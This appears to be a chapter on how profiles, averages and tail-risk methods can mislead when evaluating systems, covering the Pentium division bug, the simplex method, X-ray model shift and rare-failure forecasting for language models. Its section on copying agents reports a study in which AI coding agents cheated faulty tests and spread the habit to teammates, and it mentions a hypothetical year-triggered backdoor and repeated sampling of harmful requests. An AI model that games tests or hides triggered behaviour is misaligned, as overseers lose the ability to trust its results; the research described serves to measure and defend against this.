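A profile is useful only if it sorts inputs by the features that affect behaviour, and these may not be the ones people expect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant short passages or pictures before moral questions. They assembled 20 pleasant, 20 neutral and 20 unpleasant distractors. For instance, a model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim.

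In moral choices with a clearly right answer, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was on average 30 percentage points less likely to choose that answer after an unpleasant passage than with no passage. Most of this drop came from adding irrelevant text of any kind, since unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most nine points in any model compared with neutral ones. Unpleasantness had a larger effect when models judged other people's conduct. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, was 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant passage than with no passage, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

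Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and made it larger in some of them. With longer stories from an internet forum, the judgements still shifted, but not in a consistent direction across models.

Shaw and colleagues worked mainly with small models, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the largest they tested in the main experiments, so their figures should not be read as estimates for the leading models of late 2026. But they show how a sensible-looking profile can go wrong. A tester who sorted Gemma's judgements by topic, such as family, money or work, would miss the mood of the preceding text, which could change the verdict more than the topic did. Shaw and colleagues suggest that designers keep irrelevant material away from a model making a moral decision, which resembles Vranas's advice to avoid morally dangerous situations.

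### What a profile still leaves out

Every entry in a profile is a summary. Child 9's score for warnings combines gentle warnings with angry ones, and warnings from a favourite counsellor with those from a stranger. If the receptionist answers half of the callers in pain at once and makes the others wait two hours, her profile still lists sixty minutes for callers in pain. All the objections to averages therefore apply to each entry too. Reporting the median or the worst act for each kind of input would replace them with the weaknesses of those summaries.

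Dividing the inputs more finely helps only while there are enough data for each kind. *Situation Change* describes everyday situations by eight characteristics, including duty, adversity and deception. Splitting each into high and low gives 2⁸ = 256 kinds of situation, and most people would not meet all of them during a study. At the extreme, where every input is its own kind, the profile only records past acts and can't predict how the system will act on the next input, which will be new.

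Dividing requests into many kinds also produces false patterns. Suppose a tester describes requests by ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 kinds, and tries ten requests of each. If the system fails at random on 10% of all requests, about 13 kinds will show four or more failures out of ten by chance alone. A report that identified those 13 as weak spots would be wrong about every one. Burnell and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend choosing the important features before looking at the results and correcting for the number of comparisons.

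The choice of features can also favour somebody. A manufacturer might break down a ticket machine's failures by time of day and find nothing wrong, while a breakdown by type of bank card would show that the machine rejects every foreign card. The camp researchers dealt with this problem well by asking the people involved which differences mattered to them. Publishing item-level results also helps, because outsiders can then divide the data in their own way.

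Finally, many decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a school hires a teacher or a company releases a model. If one candidate is at least as good as the other in every row of the profile, the choice is easy. If each is better in some rows, whoever chooses has to decide how much each row matters, using a weighted average, minimum standards or both. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it lets an agent work outside a trial.

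People also need a summary short enough to read. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 809 metrics in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Parents won't read 809 scores before letting a child use a chatbot, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues propose a short summary like the nutrition label on food, with each figure linked to the metrics and transcripts behind it. A parent worried about one kind of harm could then look it up, and a researcher who disagreed with the weights could calculate a different total.

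## Who chooses the inputs

Turning a profile into one overall rate requires a guess about how often each kind of input will occur. In 1994 Intel and IBM made very different guesses about the same computer chip fault. Intel calculated that an average user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM calculated that a spreadsheet user would encounter one every 24 days.

### The Pentium division bug

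The chip was the Pentium, which Intel released in 1993. It divides using a fast version of long division, looking up each digit of the answer in a table. Five entries in the table should have been 2 but were 0. Very few pairs of numbers lead to one of these entries, but a division that reaches one skips a subtraction, which makes the rest of the answer wrong.

According to *Intel's $475 million error*, a history of the bug, Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that three Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers got it right. The news spread online and then to television. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy.

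Intel's estimate assumed that the two numbers in a division were random patterns of ones and zeros, with every pattern equally likely. One division in 9 billion then goes wrong. Intel also assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, which means one error every 9 million days. (That is closer to 25,000 years than to the 27,000 that Intel reported.)

IBM (1994) objected to both assumptions. The numbers in a spreadsheet are mostly prices, percentages and other short decimals, or results calculated from them. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 from such calculations could cause an error, and that one numerator in 100,000 would trigger it when paired with such a divisor, so one division in 100 million would go wrong. It also estimated that a spreadsheet program performs about 4,700 divisions a second while calculating, or 4.2 million a day if it calculates for fifteen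 minutes.

| | Intel | IBM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed inputs | Random bit patterns | Decimal figures | |
| Errors per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
| Days between errors | 9 million | 24 | About 380,000 |

Most of the gap comes from how much use each company assumed. With Intel's error rate and the number of division operations IBM assumed, an error would occur about every six years. With IBM's error rate and Intel's number of operations, it would occur about every 270 years.

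### Why 4.1 minus 1.1 is a dangerous divisor

Computers store numbers in binary, and 4.1 and 1.1 have no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. When a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it gets 2.9999999999999996, which a spreadsheet displays as 3.0. In binary, a number just below 3 is 10.11111…, with a long run of ones. The dangerous divisors all start with one of five short patterns of digits, followed by a run of ones. They include numbers just below 3, but not 3 itself.

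A random bit pattern almost never contains such a long run of ones in the right place, but ordinary arithmetic produces such patterns fairly often. IBM added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, and one result in 300 was a dangerous divisor. With amounts of ten dollars or more, the rate was one in 2,000. Dividing one number such as 3.7 by another produced a dangerous divisor about once in 200 tries.

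Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that the Pentium bug's error rate depended heavily on the calculation. Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* gives his range as one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable uses. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, reported an even higher rate for "bruised" integers, which he made by subtracting a millionth from whole numbers up to 100. When he divided one bruised integer by another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

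Pratt also tried random calculations in place of random numbers. He started with the number 1 and had a computer repeatedly add, subtract, multiply and divide the results. There were 12 faulty divisions in the first 50 million, or about one in 4 million. Soon afterwards, earlier errors began to spread through the stored numbers and corrupted some 1,700 further results. Counting those raises the rate to one in 30,000, so the error rate also depends on whether a wrong result caused by an earlier one counts as a new error.

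IBM's estimate of 24 days between errors needs to be interpreted as carefully as Intel's estimate of 27,000 years. The chip always gives the same answer to the same division, so it fails like System B in the earlier example. A spreadsheet that repeats the same 5,000 divisions all day tries only 5,000 inputs, so its owner may never see an error, or may see the same one at every recalculation. IBM acknowledged that a user might have far more errors than it predicted, or none. Its average is more useful for predicting a total. If 100,000 people used their computers as IBM assumed, together they would get about 4,000 errors a day, even if some people got many more than others.

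Neither estimate measures the harm an error does. In IBM's example, a contractor's after-tax income came out as $43,690.53 a year instead of $43,690.67. Few people would replace a computer over 14 cents, though an engineer might worry about an error of the same relative size.

On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, at a cost of $475 million. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler had meanwhile developed a software fix. Before each division, the program checks whether the divisor could trigger the error and, if so, multiplies both numbers by a constant that prevents it. Pratt writes that a Pentium with this fix never performs a faulty division, so its users don't need to know whether Intel or IBM was right about spreadsheets.

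### Stable, shifting and hostile inputs

Inputs can come from a stable source, from one that changes, or from an opponent who picks them to cause harm. With a stable source, such as a shop that sells much the same goods every week, last month's inputs are a good guide to next month's. The average is then a reliable forecast if somebody has measured the inputs, as Intel could have done by recording the divisions in a few hundred real spreadsheets.

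When the source changes, so does the average. If the system treats each kind of input as it did before, there is a limit to how much worse the average can get:

rise in average ≤ δ × (highest h(x) − lowest h(x))

Here h(x) is again the expected harm on inputs of kind x, and δ is the share of inputs that have changed kind. The receptionist's profile runs from one to 60 minutes, so if 5% of her calls change kind, her average can rise by at most 0.05 × 59, or about three minutes. The limit is useful when no kind of input is disastrous, but when one kind can cause a death, even a small δ allows a large increase in expected harm.

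An opponent who knows the profile will always choose the kind of input with the highest h(x), so the average equals the worst entry in the profile. On a faulty Pentium, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 always gives a wrong answer, so the error rate of one in 9 billion is irrelevant to someone who chooses that division. Quicksort's average speed is likewise irrelevant to someone who submits a list designed to slow it down.

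The same system may face all these conditions in turn. An email filter might work well for years in one office and do worse after the company opens a branch abroad. Then a fraudster might rewrite his messages until one gets through.

### The best model in a new hospital

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays may have to rely on how accurate it was elsewhere. Researchers found some reassurance for such buyers when they tested many AI models. The models that did best on data from the original source usually also did best on data from a new source. The relation between the two accuracies was close to a straight line, so the researchers called it "accuracy on the line".

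In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that this relation can hold for a new set of patients as a whole but be reversed for most of them. They trained 1,800 models to judge whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using images from four collections. They then measured each model's accuracy on other images from those collections and on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between the two accuracies was .86. Using a search algorithm, they found a subset of 55,000 of the new images, about 77%, on which the correlation was −.60.

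A minority of images can determine which of two models has the higher overall score if the models differ much more on those images than on the rest. Suppose a hospital switches to a model that is 30 percentage points more accurate on 23% of the images but five points less accurate on the other 77%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.23 × 30 − 0.77 × 5, or about three points, although most patients would have been better off with the old model.

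An algorithm that searches 71,433 images for a pattern might find one by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation using others. The correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two groups had entirely different designs. Random subsets of the images kept the usual positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

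The X-rays were the most extreme example. In six other tests, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from about 6% of a set of sketches to about half of a set of online comments. General-purpose vision-language models that the team had not trained on the original collections did not show the pattern. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was .94. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that such models are robust, because both sets of X-rays may have been equally represented in the models' training data or equally absent from it.

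MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is a stronger claim than the correlations support. A correlation of −.60 means that models with better scores in the original setting tended to do worse on those images. The top model did not necessarily come last, and it may still have been right about most of the images.

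This probably happens because models learn shortcuts, like the image classifier that relied on watermarks. A model that relies on a marking on one hospital's X-rays may miss a disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. In the study, the models with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. A hospital could test a model on those groups separately before buying it. Other shortcuts may be harder to find because models can use image features that people cannot see.

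### The simplex method

The simplex method is a well-studied example of a system that performs terribly on its worst inputs but handles everyday ones with little trouble. George Dantzig introduced it in 1947 to solve linear programs, which are problems of making the best use of limited resources. A bakery, for instance, might want to know how many loaves and cakes to bake for the greatest profit, given its flour and oven time. Each limit is an inequality, and together they enclose a flat-sided region of possible plans. If there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner of the region.

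The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Often several edges lead to better corners, and a "pivot rule" decides which to take. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published inputs on which it grows exponentially. The task is to make the last variable as large as possible, subject to

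0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

εxⱼ₋₁ ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 − εxⱼ₋₁ for every later variable

where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2. The region is a slightly squashed cube. With two variables and ε = 1/4, its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). One edge leads straight from the first corner to the last, which is the best. But x₂ also rises at every step of the long way round, so a method with an unfortunate pivot rule can visit all four corners. With d variables there are 2ᵈ corners, and a path that rises at every step still passes through all of them. For 50 variables, that path would take about 36 years at a million steps a second.

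Other methods have much better guarantees. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. In practice the ellipsoid method is much slower than the simplex method, so a company that chose between them by their worst cases would choose the slower one.

During the 1970s and 1980s, mathematicians proved that the simplex method is fast on average for several kinds of random input. As an explanation of its everyday speed, this has the same weakness as Intel's estimate, because a bakery's oven times and flour needs, like the prices in a spreadsheet, are not random. Bach and Huiberts (2025) point out in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that real linear programs have a recognisable structure that random ones lack.

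### Adding noise to the worst input

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise. An opponent chooses any input, and chance then alters every number in it slightly. If T(x) is the time taken on input x, the three kinds of analysis are:

worst case = max over x of T(x)

average case = mean of T(x) over one input distribution

smoothed case = max over x of the mean of T(x + noise)

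The noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, is proportional to the size of the numbers in the input. The smoothed case becomes the worst case as σ approaches zero, and an average case when σ is so large that the noise swamps the original input. With a small σ, the opponent controls the overall shape of the problem but not its fine detail.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time in the smoothed case, where small random changes are made to the input. An opponent can therefore make it very slow only with inputs that such changes would make much faster to solve. They argued that real problems usually come from noisy data, so people would be unlikely to meet such an input.

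Their first bound was far too large to predict any actual running time. It grew as 1/σ³⁰, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 multiplied the bound by 10⁶⁰. By 2023 other researchers had brought the growth down to 1/σ^1.5, for which the same reduction multiplies the bound by 1,000. Bach and Huiberts brought it down to 1/√σ, for which the factor is only ten. For a problem with d variables and n inequalities, their limit on the number of steps is proportional to

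d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) / √σ

They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise than this. Part of their improvement comes from adding randomness to the method itself. The method picks a goal at random, finds the corner that is best for that goal, then gradually changes the goal into the real one, moving to a new corner whenever the best one changes.

Huiberts and Bach also criticize smoothed analysis as an account of what happens in practice. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black and colleagues observe that in most real linear programs fewer than one number in 1,000 is nonzero, because each inequality involves only a few of the variables. Spielman and Teng's noise makes all the numbers nonzero. If the noise changes only the numbers that were already nonzero, the simplex method with one well-known pivot rule still takes exponential time on Klee and Minty's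 inputs.

The numbers in a real problem may also be related in ways that random noise destroys. One standard test problem includes a constraint full of figures such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. When researchers randomly changed these figures by as little as 0.1%, the original solution missed the constraint's target by an average of 150%. The people who wrote the problem cannot have regarded these figures as rough measurements.

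Bach and colleagues instead studied how people use the simplex method, by reading manuals and program code and interviewing developers. They found that working software accepts solutions that break a constraint by a tiny amount, and often shifts the limits slightly on purpose. Given these features and some assumptions about how users scale their inputs, they proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average over the program's own random shifts, so their explanation doesn't need the data to be noisy.

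The idealised textbook simplex method has no such guarantee, whichever pivot rule it uses. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture that, in the regions linear programs define, a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners. In some regions even the shortest path between two corners exceeds any polynomial bound, so a method that moves only from corner to corner can't be fast on every input. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, sees little practical relevance in this. She writes that, by an AI model's reading of the proof, the smallest such region has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and that real simplex software does not stay exactly on the corners.

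### AI agents that copy one another

A system's inputs may also come from other copies of itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents built on six models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the faulty test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

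Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16, which shared a file showing the code each member had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents did. Vaid traced this to the statement in their instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that statement, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the file was empty. Among agents working alone with the statement included, 30 of 68 cheated.

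| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team file, without the sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| An empty team file, with the sentence | 33% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| Three accepted cheats | 100% |

These figures come from several experiments that used partly different problems, so small differences between rows mean little. In the experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats, for example, 44% of agents cheated when that number was zero.

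Agents may have copied because acceptance seemed like permission, and because the teammate's code showed them how to pass the faulty test. Vaid's results support both explanations. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw the same code with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also cheated when they had little reason to think it was allowed. Most copied a cheat even when the file labelled it as rejected, and about a third still cheated in the experiment where an AI reviewer made the judgement.

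The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

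The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna depends on what its agents have seen. It was 7% for agents working alone on these problems and 96% for agents that had just seen one accepted cheat. Any figure between them is an average for some mixture of the two situations. The mixture made no difference for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was zero in all of these experiments.

With teams, nobody can fix the mixture of inputs in advance, because each agent's act becomes part of its teammates' next input. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of cheating if it sees only honest work and a 94% chance if it sees at least one accepted cheat. Suppose also that each agent in the first round independently has a 4% chance of cheating, and that the system accepts every cheat. In a team of four, the chance that at least one of an agent's three teammates cheated is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%, so the expected rate of cheating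 in the second round is about 14%. In a team of 16 with the same model and task, the chance is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or about 46%, and the expected rate is about 45%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and also planted honest agents. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

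The habit of cheating carried over more when an agent stayed in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though the team file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose file had been empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A test that starts a new conversation for every problem would therefore miss much of this effect.

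All of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments cannot show how often an accepted cheat would appear in a company's own team of agents, and the rates in the table cannot be turned into a forecast without that figure. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work during testing, and that systems accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

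## What a limited test shows about rare acts

Even if a tester draws inputs from exactly the mix that users will supply, the worst act in the test will probably be milder than the worst act in use, because there is usually far more use than testing. Suppose no two acts are equally bad and the system behaves the same way throughout. The worst act of all is then equally likely to be any one of them. With n acts in the test and m in use, the chance that the worst one comes in use is

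m / (n + m)

For 1,000 tests and a million uses, this is 99.9%.

As with the two surgeons, the busier system often has the worse record. If one of a hotel's two identical lifts makes nine times as many trips as the other, the formula gives a 90% chance that it has had the longest delay. It would be fairer to compare the quieter lift's trips with an equal number of the busier lift's, chosen at random.

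Attacks have a similar effect, since a system that many people have tried to break will tend to have a worse record than an equally safe one that nobody has attacked. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition alone, without any change in wording. They put 313 harmful requests to five small AI models, taking first one answer per request and then 10,000. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

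| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo did better than Llama-3.1-8B in both columns, but comparing Olmo after 10,000 answers with Llama-3.1-8B after one would make Olmo look about 11 times as bad. Even when models are tested equally, their ranking can depend on the number of answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

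Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with 10,000 safe answers each would have at least one answer flagged, and so would appear to have failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least on its answers.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Often a test contains no failures at all. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

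(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed to surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies the rule to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, the limit is 15% of pages, and after 200 it is 1.5%. (The exact limit for 20 pages is 13.9%, so the rule is slightly pessimistic for short records.)

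Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or 99%. In ten million uses it will happen about ten times, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 22,000. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

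To show that a system commits an act less than once in a million tests, a tester needs three million tests in which the act never occurs. Showing that an aircraft meets the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

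The chance that the failure rate is below 3/n depends partly on what was plausible before the test, so the rule does not show that this chance is 95%. Winkler and two colleagues argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people should include such prior knowledge in the calculation. If the new operation is a small variation on one that kills 1% of patients, a death rate near 10% was unlikely before the test. Someone who assumes no prior knowledge still has to choose among several standard ways to represent ignorance. After 100 trials without a failure, one gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 102 and another gives 1 in 202.

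Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the upper limit out of caution can lead to a worse choice. A hospital that treated 10% as the new operation's death rate would prefer an old one that kills 5% of patients, even if the new one is probably safer.

The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. System B's failures are tied to one kind of request, so a tester learns no more from running the same 100 requests 100 times each than from running them once, and the limit is 3%, not 0.03%.

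OpenAI tests new models on a large scale by taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last answer and having the new model write a replacement. But *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot assess behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

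A large sample doesn't help if the test differs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's worst forecast for its model GPT-5.4, which was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

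### Forecasting from near misses

AI models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". If two queries have elicitation probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion for a harmful answer, both will probably get safe answers in a single test, although the first is a million times as likely to get a harmful one.

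Jones and colleagues use these probabilities, written p₁ to pₙ for n queries, to define three measures of risk:

worst-query risk = the highest pᵢ

behaviour frequency = the share of queries whose pᵢ is above a chosen threshold

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior occurs at least once if the model answers each query once. It can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behavior. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting it, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

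Much of the risk in use tends to come from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, which a small test is likely to miss. To forecast these probabilities, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest in the test, convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that the highest points lie close to a straight line for many distributions. They therefore fit a line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

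Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer:

| Share of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
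| Top 0.1% (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although the worst query in the test did so only about once in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using 100,000 computer-written queries for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

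Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The forecasting method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence.

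Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The average error in worst-query risk was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. In absolute terms, the average error was under two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The choice of method mattered most when Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour frequency, which is how often queries would exceed a threshold that few or none in the test had reached. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor in the thousands. A curve that fits ordinary queries well can give very poor forecasts for extreme ones.

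The main assumption is that inputs in the test and in real use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution shifts, or when attackers adapt to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day.

Angell and colleagues show how much the exact wording of a request can matter. They had an AI model rephrase harmful requests without using tricks. By their estimate, one request drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B about once in eight million attempts, but the most effective of its 25 rewordings did so 28% of the time. A test that used only the original wording would not reveal the higher rate.

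### Making rare failures common

Forecasts like these require the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring a very small probability by repeating the query takes thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with a standard technique, importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. In their tests, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

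*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure from the model's answers alone. It studies harmless but costly failures, such as answers that run on far too long. The method approaches a failure in stages. A tester might start with 100 random prompts, keep the ten with the longest answers, and generate 100 variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those ten. She then repeats this with the new prompts. If, after three rounds, 20 of the latest 100 answers exceed the length that counts as a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 prompts to produce 20 such answers.

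Eshra and colleagues made their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words and word fragments. The probability of a failure varied greatly with how they did this, so they present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the failure.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

None of these methods works well if the failures have a trigger that the tests never come near. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It could pass any number of tests on present-day inputs and then fail constantly when that year arrived.

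Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate such risks from a model's internal structure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags any plan likely to cause large-scale harm. Even billions of sample projects might not set off the detector. The aim is to estimate how likely it is to go off, even if no one has found a project that triggers it.

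The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could work. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see the detector go off, but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately.

Like the earlier calculation for aircraft backups, this one depends heavily on assuming independence. If the same inputs always met all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore needs a way to work out from the model which conditions tend to occur together.

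ARC's simplest method describes the inputs by a normal distribution. It then calculates approximately how each layer of the network would transform that distribution, ending with a probability for the detector's output, without running the model on an actual input. The approach had not beaten importance sampling in experiments when ARC first described it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem using small language models and precisely defined inputs.

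In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on simple networks whose internal numbers are random, as they are before training. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With as much computation as N samples require, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, where sampling would probably find no cases.

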